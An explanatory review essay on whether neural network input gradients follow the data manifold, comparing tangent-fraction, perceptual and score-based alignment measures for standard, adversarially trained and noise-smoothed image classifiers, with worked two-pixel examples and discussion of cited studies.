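# Do neural network input gradients follow the data? Standard, robust and energy-based models compared

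## What is an input gradient, and what does it mean for it to follow the data?

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one number for each class. Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of those numbers with respect to every pixel, so each entry gives the rate at which that number changes as the pixel brightens. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays this vector as an image called a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the largest derivatives. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the method but notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

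How noisy these gradient maps are depends on the training. Networks trained only to fit labels on clean images usually give maps that look like static. Networks also trained to keep their output stable under small changes to the input give maps with recognisable outlines, although their training did not reward outlines. A common explanation is that natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the gradients of the stable networks lie more nearly along that surface. This is roughly what it means for a gradient to follow the data, but this description covers several different claims.

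### The gradient of a very small classifier

Take images of only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a classifier that sorts them into "light" and "dark". It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit:

f_light = 3x₁ + x₂

f_dark = x₁ − x₂ + 2

The input gradient of the light logit is its list of coefficients, (3, 1), for every image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a linear model like this one and extended the idea to deep networks. Near any given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network with a linear function whose weight vector is the gradient. A deep network's gradient therefore varies from image to image, and each gradient describes only the effect of small changes to its image.

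The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. At the mid-grey image (0.5, 0.5), both logits equal 2 and each class has probability one half, so the gradient of log p_light is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log-probability of the correct label, so if that label is "light", the loss gradient is (−1, −1).

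So one classifier at one image has a logit gradient of (3, 1) and a loss gradient of (−1, −1), which are not parallel. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. The probabilities, loss and loss gradient stay the same because the softmax cancels the added function. In the example, subtracting x₁ − x₂ from both logits leaves 2x₁ + 2x₂ for "light" and a constant 2 for "dark". The predictions don't change, but the gradient of the light logit is now (2, 2). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports the same kind of change to VGG19, a large network pretrained on photographs. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while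 heatmaps computed after the softmax did not change.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because they wanted pictures of one class only, and a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Papers on alignment use both kinds of gradient, and a measurement made on one does not carry over to the other.

### The surface on which images lie

A handwritten 3 on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels is a point in a 256-dimensional space. Gradually slanting the digit moves this point along a curve, and varying the stroke thickness as well extends the curve into a two-dimensional sheet. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker) lists seven such changes for digits: two shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of shearing and squeezing, and line thickness. Varying n such quantities produces a manifold of images with at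 most n dimensions. Slant and thickness vary in real handwriting, and *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) provides a way to measure both in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to natural data in general. The hypothesis is that data density concentrates near low-dimensional manifolds (Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, 2011, *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*). In the digit example, nearly all points in the 256-dimensional space look like static, and the digits occupy a thin sheet within it.

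If we slant an image of a 3 by a tiny amount, subtract the original and divide by the amount of slant, we get another image, with positive values along one edge of each stroke and negative values along the other. This image is a tangent vector. All combinations of such vectors make up the tangent space at that 3, which is the set of directions in which the image can change slightly and remain a plausible digit. The tangent space approximates the manifold well only near that 3, because the manifold bends sharply. Simard and colleagues point out that when a 3 slides upward, the pixel at the top middle goes from black to white three times.

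Whether a gradient follows the data depends on which surface is meant. Simard and colleagues wanted classifiers that ignore changes such as slant, because a slanted 3 is still a 3. If a network ignores slant and thickness completely, its gradient is at right angles to both tangent vectors, which is the opposite of following them. Rifai and colleagues likewise put different classes on separate manifolds, with few data points in the regions between them. For a class gradient to run along the data, the surface must also contain directions in which one class gradually changes into another, as when the open left side of a 3 closes to form an 8. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) use such a surface in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They fit one generative model to a whole dataset and treat the images it can produce as the manifold.

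### Splitting a gradient in two

Visual impressions are a poor basis for comparing gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the gradients of standard networks as "highly structured", while *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) describes them as very unstructured. Projecting gradients onto the tangent space gives a number to compare instead.

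If every real image in the two-pixel world is uniform, with x₁ = x₂, the data manifold is the diagonal line, and its tangent space at any point consists of the multiples of the unit vector u = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting the logit gradient g = (3, 1) onto this space gives the tangent part, (g·u)u = (4/√2)u = (2, 2). The off-manifold component is the remainder, (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). The two parts are perpendicular, since 2·1 + 2·(−1) = 0, and their squared lengths, 8 and 2, add up to the squared length of g, which is 10. In higher dimensions the split is still unique, and the projection is UUᵀg, where the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space.

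The tangent fraction is the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient. Here it is √8/√10, or about 0.89. The fraction ranges from 0 for a gradient perpendicular to the tangent space to 1 for a gradient within it. Bordt and colleagues apply this measure to logit gradients. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it to loss gradients and calls it an alignment score, written equivalently as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) measures the off-manifold share of the squared length, so a tangent fraction of 0.89 corresponds to 0.2.

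A second classifier has the light logit 10x₁ − 6x₂ and a constant dark logit of 2. On any uniform image of brightness b, its light logit is 4b, the same as for the classifier with logits 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 2, so the two give the same probabilities on every real image. Because the data determine only the tangent part of the gradient, the classifiers share that part, (2, 2), but the second classifier's gradient, (10, −6), also has a long off-manifold component, (8, −8). Its tangent fraction is 0.24, compared with 1 for the gradient (2, 2).

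A tangent fraction needs a baseline, because even a random vector has some component along any surface. In a d-dimensional space, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions. The tangent space of a k-dimensional manifold contains k of these directions, so it gets about k/d of the squared length. The tangent fraction compares lengths rather than squared lengths, so its chance level is about √(k/d). Bordt and colleagues generated digits on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 32 by 32 = 1,024 pixels, where chance is about 0.1.

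The chance level depends on the dataset. For their version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, they used a 144-dimensional manifold, which puts chance at about 0.22. A fraction of 0.2 would therefore be double the chance level on the digits but no better than chance on the photographs. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels adds no new variation among them but lowers chance to 0.012. If k is close to d, every vector scores near 1 and the measure is useless. For real photographs, both k and the tangent space are estimates, usually from an autoencoder.

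### Four things that "aligned" can mean

Papers on input gradients use the word for at least four properties.

- Tangent alignment: the gradient lies mostly in the tangent space of the data manifold.
- Perceptual alignment: people who look at the gradient recognise features of the object or of the target class. The literature speaks of perceptually aligned gradients, though Srinivas and colleagues found the term in use both for this and for a network's ability to generate images when one repeatedly follows its gradient.
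- Score alignment: the gradient resembles the score, which is the gradient of the log of the data density and points towards more probable images. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that one can read the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised density over images of that class. The logit gradient is then the score of this implied density, and it may or may not match the score of the real data.
- Input alignment: the gradient resembles the image itself. Etmann and colleagues measure this as |⟨x, g⟩|/‖g‖, the absolute inner product of image and gradient divided by the length of the gradient.

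These properties are not equivalent. A random vector from the tangent space has a tangent fraction of 1. Bordt and colleagues point out that such a vector looks structured, but its structure may be unrelated to the class, and the vector does not depend on the network. Tangent alignment also ignores sign. Reversing a gradient that matches the score makes it point towards less probable images but leaves its tangent fraction unchanged. Bordt and colleagues prove a link from score alignment to tangent alignment, assuming that the data concentrate uniformly around the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues quantify perceptual alignment by similarity to the score, but they present this measure as a proxy.

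Input alignment differs most from the others. As Etmann and colleagues warn, it depends on how the pixels are expressed. In the two-pixel world, subtracting 0.5 from every pixel, a routine kind of preprocessing, turns the mid-grey image into (0, 0). Its input alignment drops to zero, while the gradient and the tangent space do not change. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study an extreme form of input alignment, in which the gradient of every output at a training point is a multiple of that point. They link it to sparse data, where training points are too few, or too discrete, for the manifold hypothesis to apply. In their experiment on a subset of MNIST, this alignment fell as data augmentation filled in the space between examples. A gradient can therefore look like its input even when the network has learned each example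 as an isolated point rather than as part of a surface.

Recent papers still conflate these meanings. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) refers to "perceptually aligned, manifold-conforming gradients" as if these were one property. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses "alignment score" in yet another sense, to mean the average cosine of the angles between two subspaces: the main directions of variation in natural images and those of a model's "perceptual manifold". That score stays close to chance even for robust networks, which does not contradict a high tangent fraction because it measures a different object.

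### Robust training, and the question it raises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier labels it differently. Etmann and colleagues define robustness at a point as the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

The two-pixel classifiers that agree on all real images differ sharply in how close the decision boundary is to an image. Both label the uniform image (0.6, 0.6) "light", by 2.4 to 2. For the classifier with gradient (2, 2), the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), a real mid-grey image on which the classes tie, at a distance of 0.14. For the classifier with gradient (10, −6), the nearest boundary point is about (0.57, 0.62), which is only 0.034 away and hardly darker on average than the original. The boundary is so close because this gradient has a large off-manifold component.

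The experiments repeatedly use three methods to make networks robust. One is adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most within a set distance, then updates the network on the perturbed image. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps up the loss gradient and moves the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step goes too far.

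Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's output with its average over many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added. The averaged output changes slowly as the input moves, so it is possible to certify a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

The gradient-norm penalty adds a term λ‖∇L‖² to the training loss L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and λ sets the penalty's strength. Etmann and colleagues train with this penalty and use its older name, double backpropagation. Srinivas and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the network's output, and note that such a penalty is equivalent to training on noisy inputs in the limit of infinitely many noise samples.

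These methods contain no description of the manifold and discourage sensitivity equally in every direction, so it is odd that the resulting gradients favour the directions of the data. One possible explanation is that the network has learned the structure of the data and the gradient shows this. Another is that robust training reduces sensitivity wherever the labels do not require it, in which case a high tangent fraction reveals little about what the network has learned. The question is whether alignment, in any of its four senses, indicates that a function reflects the structure of its data.

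## How can alignment be measured when the shape of the data is unknown?

For the two-pixel images, the tangent space follows from the definition of the data, but nobody can write such a definition for photographs. Researchers therefore either build a substitute surface whose tangent spaces they can compute or compare the gradient with something that doesn't require a surface.

### Building a surface with an autoencoder

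An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the image. A variational autoencoder adds a training term that makes the codes of the whole dataset roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a new, plausible image. The images the decoder can produce form a surface of at most k dimensions, and the decoder's derivatives give the surface's tangent spaces.

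Bordt and colleagues use this in what they call the generative approach:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the original images. For the 32 by 32 digits, the code has 10 numbers.
2. Pass the whole dataset through it and train an auxiliary classifier to recover the original labels. On the digits, this classifier recovered 96% of the test labels.
3. Draw random codes, decode them into new images and let the auxiliary classifier label them. A digit stays in the dataset with a probability equal to the square of the classifier's confidence, which removes many malformed ones.
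4. At each new image, differentiate every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. The k resulting vectors span the tangent space.
5. Train a fresh classifier on the new images, compute its gradients and project them.

The vectors from step 4 are usually neither perpendicular nor of unit length. If J is the matrix with these vectors as columns, multiplying a gradient by JJᵀ therefore moves it into the tangent space but distorts its length. In the two-pixel world, a decoder that turns one number z into the image (z, z) has the single tangent vector (1, 1). Multiplying the gradient (3, 1) by JJᵀ gives (4, 4), twice the correct projection, and a "tangent fraction" of 1.79. Peng and colleagues avoid this with a singular value decomposition of J, which yields perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space.

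Every image in the generated dataset lies exactly on a known surface, but none of the images is real. This matters little for digits. For photographs, variational autoencoders need codes almost as long as the images to produce convincing results, so the tangent fraction can barely distinguish a gradient from a random vector. If the code length k were 90% of the image dimension d, a random vector would already have a tangent fraction of about 0.95.

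For photographs and medical images, Bordt and colleagues therefore switch to a reconstructive approach. They pass each real image through an autoencoder and train the classifier on the reconstructions, using the original labels. On CIFAR-10, their VGG16 classifier reached 94.1% test accuracy. The tangent spaces again come from the decoder, but they are less certain to be correct. The generated digits came from random codes that vary in all k directions, so the data vary in every tangent direction. But the codes of real images may fill only part of the code space, in which case the decoder's tangent space includes directions in which the data do not vary.

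### Do people see the difference?

An alignment measure is more useful if it tracks what people see in a gradient. Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare pairs of images, and told them nothing about gradients or manifolds. The students could also answer that the two images were similar. The images were attributions, which assign each pixel a share in the network's output. The raw gradient is the simplest attribution, and Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel.

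| Question | Lower tangent fraction | Higher tangent fraction | Chose lower | Chose higher | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: which better highlights the object? | Gradient (0.27) | Input × Gradient (0.43) | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Digits: which is more structured? | Off-manifold part (0) | Tangent part (1) | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Digits: which is more structured? | One attribution (0.32) | Another for the same digit (0.38) | 143 | 315 | 142 |

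The 580 to 0 result is the most lopsided and probably the least informative, because the tangent part of any vector is a combination of the decoder's derivatives and so resembles pen strokes whatever the classifier has learned. The CIFAR-10 result has a different problem. Multiplying a gradient by the image makes the image itself visible in the attribution, which could help people find the object even if the tangent fraction had no effect.

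The third comparison is the fairest test. The average fractions differed by only 0.06, and 69% of the choices that expressed a preference favored the attribution with the higher fraction. The counts overstate the evidence, since the 300 answers on CIFAR-10, for example, came from 30 people judging a pool of 15 cases. The study supports a link between tangent fraction and visible structure, but it used only networks without robust training, so participants did not compare the gradients of standard and robust networks.

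### Comparing the gradient with a score

Srinivas and colleagues replace the human judges with a computed similarity between the gradient and the score. They take the score from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. At its core is a denoiser D(x, σ), which receives an image x containing Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns its best estimate of the clean image. The score of the noisy images is then

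(D(x, σ) − x) / σ².

We can check the formula on a single pixel. Suppose its clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. The noisy values then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.25. If the noisy value is 1, the best estimate of the clean value is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the formula gives (0.8 − 1)/0.25 = −0.8. The derivative of the noisy distribution's log-density at 1 is −1/1.25, which is also −0.8.

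The result depends on the noise level σ. At very low noise, the score points mostly straight back towards the manifold. For data on a flat subspace, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) derives a perpendicular part of the score that grows as the noise shrinks. At very high noise, the denoiser can return little more than a blur. Srinivas and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 for ImageNet-64x64, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, because the scores looked best at those levels. They fixed these values before measuring any similarity, so they did not tune them to the outcome, but the similarity measure still depends on a reference chosen for its visual quality.

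LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the similarity by running two images through AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and calculating how much the internal activations differ. Lower values mean greater similarity, so the published graphs show 1 − LPIPS.

LPIPS was a natural choice because it matches human judgments of photographs well. But gradients have positive and negative entries and no natural brightness scale, so a researcher must first decide how to turn them into pictures. LPIPS also compares features that AlexNet learned from ordinary images. The size of a difference in LPIPS is hard to interpret too. *UniSlider* (2026) points out that learned perceptual metrics are trained on judgments of which image is closer to a reference, not how much closer it is. In its user study of edited images, metric values still rose almost linearly with the change that people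 perceived, but this may not hold for pictures of gradients.

Researchers also have to choose which gradient to compare. On ImageNet-64x64, Srinivas and colleagues compare the logit gradient of the predicted class with the score of a diffusion model for that class. For their main CIFAR-10 results, they sum the logit gradients of all classes and use a diffusion model that ignores class. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with single classes, they saw no qualitative difference. Logit gradients can change while every prediction stays the same, so in both versions a high similarity depends on the particular logits that training produced as well as on the network's predictions.

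### Following the gradient to another class

The oldest test in common use picks a target class different from the image's own and changes the image in many small steps along the gradient that raises the target's output. It needs neither an autoencoder nor a diffusion model. The total change must be large enough for a person to see. The network passes if the result shows features of the target class, such as a beak when the target is "bird". Srinivas and colleagues trace this kind of image generation with robust classifiers to 2019 work by Santurkar and colleagues. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for this ability in the same year.

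The test can detect a difference between the two classifiers that agree on every uniform two-pixel image. Both label the image (0.4, 0.4) "dark". A step of length 0.3 along one classifier's gradient, (2, 2), leads to about (0.61, 0.61), a real, lighter image. A step of the same length along the other's gradient, (10, −6), raises the "light" logit more but leads to about (0.66, 0.25), which does not correspond to any real image.

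With deep networks the result is harder to interpret. The gradient changes at every step, so the final picture depends on many gradients, most of them computed at images that are neither the original nor a natural photograph. The picture also depends on the step size, the distance limit and the starting image, and people judge it by eye. The test is good at revealing large differences between two networks, but it does not produce a number that can be compared with a tangent fraction at a single image.

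### Converting one measure into another

Some of the numerical measures convert exactly into one another. If τ is the tangent fraction, τ² is the tangent share of the gradient's squared length, and the off-manifold share that Srinivas and colleagues use is 1 − τ². Squaring makes the scores look lower, so the CIFAR-10 fractions of 0.27 and 0.43 in the user study correspond to about 7% and 18% of the squared length.

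Srinivas and colleagues prove that 1 − τ² also describes how a network's output changes under very small noise. If u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the output changes by approximately g·u, where g is the gradient, and the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If the tangent part of the noise is removed, the change depends only on the gradient's off-manifold component, g_off, and its average square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second average by the first gives ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², which is 1 − τ².

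In that theorem, the off-manifold noise occupies d − k dimensions and the tangent noise only k, so for CIFAR-10 with k = 144 the off-manifold noise is typically about 4.5 times as long. Srinivas and colleagues instead compare perturbations of a fixed size in their experiments. Neither group's paper gives the conversion for that case, but deriving it takes only a few lines.

A random perturbation of length ε inside the tangent space spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over k directions. To first order, the average squared change in the output is therefore

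on-manifold: ε²‖g‖² · τ²/k.

A random perturbation of the same length at right angles to the tangent space has d − k directions to spread over, which gives

off-manifold: ε²‖g‖² · (1 − τ²)/(d − k).

Setting the two equal gives τ²(d − k) = (1 − τ²)k, so τ² = k/d. A network therefore responds equally to small random on- and off-manifold perturbations of the same size exactly when its gradient's tangent fraction is at the chance level, √(k/d). It responds more to on-manifold perturbations than to off-manifold ones when the fraction is above this level, and less when it is below.

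A network's gradient can be mostly off the manifold even when the network is more sensitive to perturbations along it, so these two descriptions only seem to contradict each other. With τ = 0.27, k = 144 and d = 3,072, about 93% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold, yet the average squared response to an on-manifold perturbation is 1.6 times that to an off-manifold perturbation of the same size.

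### How far can the numbers be trusted?

The conversion also shows that two studies disagree. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with little or no robust training react more to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones of the same size. To first order, this means their gradients' alignment is below chance. Bordt and colleagues found that the average gradient of a standard network was aligned above chance on every dataset they tried, including CIFAR-10.

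Several differences between the experiments could account for this. The perturbations had a finite size, so curvature in the network's response may matter. The first group measured the change in all outputs together, while the second took the gradient of one logit. Averaging output changes gives more weight to images with large gradients, whereas averaging tangent fractions weights every image equally. The experiments also used different networks and autoencoders.

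The choice of images is perhaps the most interesting candidate. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on photographs reconstructed from 144 numbers each. Srinivas and colleagues trained their networks on the original photographs but took the tangent spaces from an autoencoder with 128-number codes. The fine texture that such an autoencoder discards may be real and may help predict the label. A network that relies on this texture would get a low tangent fraction even though its gradient follows something in the data. In these experiments, "off-manifold" always means off the autoencoder's surface, which leaves out much of the detail in photographs.

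Nobody knows the correct k either. The two groups used 144 and 128 for the same photographs. This changes the chance level only from 0.22 to 0.20, but k also determines which directions count as part of the data. If k is too small, real variation is counted as off-manifold, and if it is too large, the tangent space includes directions that the data do not use. Comparing networks on the same estimated surface is safer than comparing absolute values across studies, although the surface may still suit one network's features better than another's.

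To check how much the autoencoder influenced the results, Bordt and colleagues repeated the digit experiment ten times with new random seeds for the autoencoder, the generated dataset and the classifier. The ranking of attribution methods stayed the same in nine of the runs, and in the tenth no method seemed to improve on the plain gradient. This suggests that the ranking was not due to chance. The repeats do not test the autoencoder's error on real images, because in the generative approach each new autoencoder defines the manifold of its own dataset and so has no error by construction.

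Their chance level for chest X-rays seems to be wrong. They give it as 0.20, but they describe images of 57,344 pixels and codes of 7,168 numbers, which imply √(7,168/57,344), or 0.35. A level of 0.20 would be correct if the images had three colour channels, as the eye photographs in the same study do. The X-ray fractions they plot run from roughly 0.15 to 0.40, so the claim that these gradients beat chance depends on which chance level is right.

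### Newer ways to find the tangent space

Recent work still uses the tangent fraction, now with stronger generative models. Peng and colleagues compute tangent spaces from two face generators and from the ready-made autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. That autoencoder learned from very large image collections, so it is less tied to the quirks of one small dataset. With it, ordinary face-recognition networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above chance. The calculation takes so much computation that they ran this part of the study on images of 64 by 64 pixels.

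Diffusion models can be used to find the tangent space without a bottleneck of k numbers. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses the fact that scores at very low noise are nearly at right angles to the manifold. The method stacks the scores from many points close to an image in a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. Directions with large singular values span the space at right angles to the manifold, and directions with small ones span the tangent space. The number of directions with small singular values is an estimate of k, which an autoencoder's designer has to choose in advance.

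*Landing with the Score* (2025) proves a result that applies even more directly to the tangent fraction. As the noise goes to zero, an ideal denoiser's matrix of derivatives approaches the projection onto the tangent space. This happens because the denoiser moves a point to the nearest place on the manifold, which cancels small displacements off the manifold and keeps those along it. In the two-pixel world, the denoiser replaces both pixels with their average, so all four entries of the matrix are ½. Multiplying the gradient (3, 1) by this matrix gives its tangent part, (2, 2).

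Real diffusion models only approximate this. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the eigenvalues of the score's derivative matrix to separate tangent directions from off-manifold ones. It notes that this matrix is not exactly symmetric for a learned score, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and that the score is usually poorly trained away from the data when the noise is zero. The theorem therefore holds in the zero-noise limit, where the network is least reliable, and anyone using it must again choose a noise level. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same eigenvalues to label perturbations as on- or off-manifold.

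*GeoEdit* (2026) avoids these derivatives. It perturbs a noisy version of the image many times, uses the diffusion model to denoise each copy, and estimates the tangent space from the main directions in which the results vary. It also gives a bound on the error. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) shows that the derivatives of a flow map, a network that jumps from a noisy image to a clean one, remove the off-manifold part of any gradient backpropagated through the map. This works well for steering image generation, but it does not by itself give a tangent fraction, because the same derivatives can stretch or shrink the part along the manifold.

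Other recent measures do not use a generative model. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) finds the main directions in which a hidden layer's activity varies and computes how much of the network's derivative matrix they explain. The method takes little compute, but it describes hidden activity rather than pixels. It also fits one flat subspace to the whole dataset, whereas the tangent space of a curved manifold changes from point to point.

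*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measures how much a classifier's gradient changes as the noise in the image changes, and reports smaller changes for a robust classifier than for a non-robust one on photographs of faces. Such stability is useful for guiding a diffusion model, but a gradient can be stable without being aligned with the data. For example, the two-pixel classifier with gradient (10, −6) has the same gradient for every image and at every noise level, yet most of that gradient is off the manifold.

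## How do the gradients of standard and robust networks differ?

Researchers noticed the difference by eye before anyone measured it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly wanted to explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. They also displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks as pictures, and described those of the robust networks as "significantly more human-aligned". They did not measure this alignment, so readers had to judge it from the pictures. They reasoned that people do not react to very small changes in pixels, so a network trained to ignore such changes should depend on features closer to the ones people use.

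The same paper contains an artificial dataset on which the two kinds of training lead to very different gradients. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of any one of these features matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

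The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore has a gradient with 10,000 equal entries and a zero for the first feature. If an adversary shifts every feature by 0.08 against the label, the expected value of the average moves from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the classifier is almost always wrong. The same shift cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier whose gradient is non-zero only for that feature keeps its accuracy of 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, gives over 99% accuracy on such data but under 1% when the data is attacked. Adversarial training gives 95% with or without the attack.

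The standard gradient in this example is spread thinly across the weak features because each of them carries a little information about the label. Linear classifiers on MNIST showed a similar pattern. The standard classifier put weight even on weakly correlated features, while the robust one put none on features below a certain threshold. When training data is limited, some weak correlations also arise by chance. A gradient that looks like noise may therefore reflect both real and chance correlations, and a picture of it doesn't show which are which.

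### Drawing objects with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the observation to generate images. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with adversarial training. To generate an image of a chosen class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of that class and drew a random seed image from it. They then changed the seed by projected gradient descent, this time lowering the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it.

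The generated ImageNet images, at 224 by 224 pixels, contained recognisable objects. Santurkar and colleagues rated them with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. The robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a network built to generate images, and 332 for real training images. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored higher, with 9.2 compared with 7.5 for the robust classifier.

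The ImageNet score overstates the quality of the method's images. Santurkar and colleagues themselves explain that each generated image is in effect an adversarial example, and adversarial examples often fool other networks too, so the separate classifier would assign high confidence even to a flawed image. The robust classifier scored 36.0 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, against 7.4 for BigGAN. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The seeds also help, because a distribution fitted to one class already contains that class's typical colours and coarse layout.

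The network used to generate the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of images correctly, yet its gradients could produce convincing features of 1,000 classes. The quality of a network's gradients is therefore at least partly separate from its accuracy.

The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. However, following the gradients of some robust classifiers did not produce a meaningful change of animal, because they had learned to tell horses and zebras apart partly by the background. These classifiers were adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel instead of on the total length of the perturbation. Robust training does not ensure that a gradient highlights the object, since the gradient can only show features that the network uses, and these may include the background.

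### The same effect without adversarial training

Both studies used adversarial training, so recognisable gradients might have been peculiar to that method. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) repeated the image experiments with randomized smoothing. Their main network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, without any adversarial examples.

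At each of 300 steps, they made 20 copies of the current image with different noise added to each, averaged the gradients of the target class's logit at those copies, and moved the image along the average. They limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 40. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, this allows a typical change of about 0.1 per value, which is easily visible.

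This kind of search returned a grainy version of the original photograph when it used a standard network. It produced features of the target class when it used the smoothed network or an adversarially trained one. The smoothed network's images often lacked overall coherence, though, and one attempt at a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

With little noise (σ = 0.25), the search scattered features of the target class across the picture, while with more noise (σ = 1) it tended to produce a single object. More noise also makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate. Adding adversarial training to the base network gives much better certified accuracy, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did not change the images much.

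This is good evidence that the effect does not require adversarial examples, but the experiment changed two things at once by training the network on noisy images and averaging its gradients over noise. Averaging alone can raise the tangent fraction. Bordt and colleagues averaged a standard network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, a method called SmoothGrad, and the fraction rose on digits enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels but not on the same digits at 32 by 32.

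### How much of the gradient lies along the surface?

The early studies showed that people recognise something in robust gradients, but a recognisable gradient could still lie mostly off the manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies on the manifold, using their generated 32 by 32 digits. They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, once normally and once adversarially.

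The mean tangent fraction was 0.31 for the standard network and 0.68 for the robust one. The other columns of this table follow from these averages by geometry and the small-perturbation formulas given earlier.

| Vector | Tangent fraction | Share of squared length in the tangent space | Angle to the tangent space | Response to on-manifold noise relative to off-manifold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
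| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 84° | 1 |
| Standard gradient | 0.31 | 10% | 72° | 11 |
| Robust gradient | 0.68 | 46% | 47° | 87 |

The last column compares the average squared changes in the output for small random perturbations of equal size. By that measure, the standard network is far more sensitive along the manifold than away from it, and the ratio between the two sensitivities is about eight times larger for the robust network.

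Measured by share of squared length, the robust gradient looks less aligned with the data manifold. Its off-manifold component is about 0.73 times as long as the whole gradient, slightly longer than the tangent component. Errors in estimating the tangent space cannot explain this, because the tangent space of the generated digits is known exactly. The claim that robust training confines gradients to the data manifold is therefore too strong, at least for this network.

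Robust training still had a much larger effect than changing how the gradient is displayed. Multiplying the standard gradient by the image, the best of the three alternatives tested on these digits, raised the fraction only to 0.40. Adversarial training also increased the fraction on all four datasets where Bordt and colleagues tested it.

The figure of 0.68 comes from one rather severe training recipe. Each training step used a maximum perturbation length of 1, 4 or 8, chosen at random, and took 100 search steps to look for the worst perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 8 can change all 1,024 pixels by a quarter of the full range. A milder recipe might have given a different fraction.

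### Alignment rises and then falls during training

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the fraction during training on the digits. Before training, the network's weights are random and the fraction is at chance level. It rises quickly in the early steps. In the standard network, it then declines as the network fits the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevents this decline.

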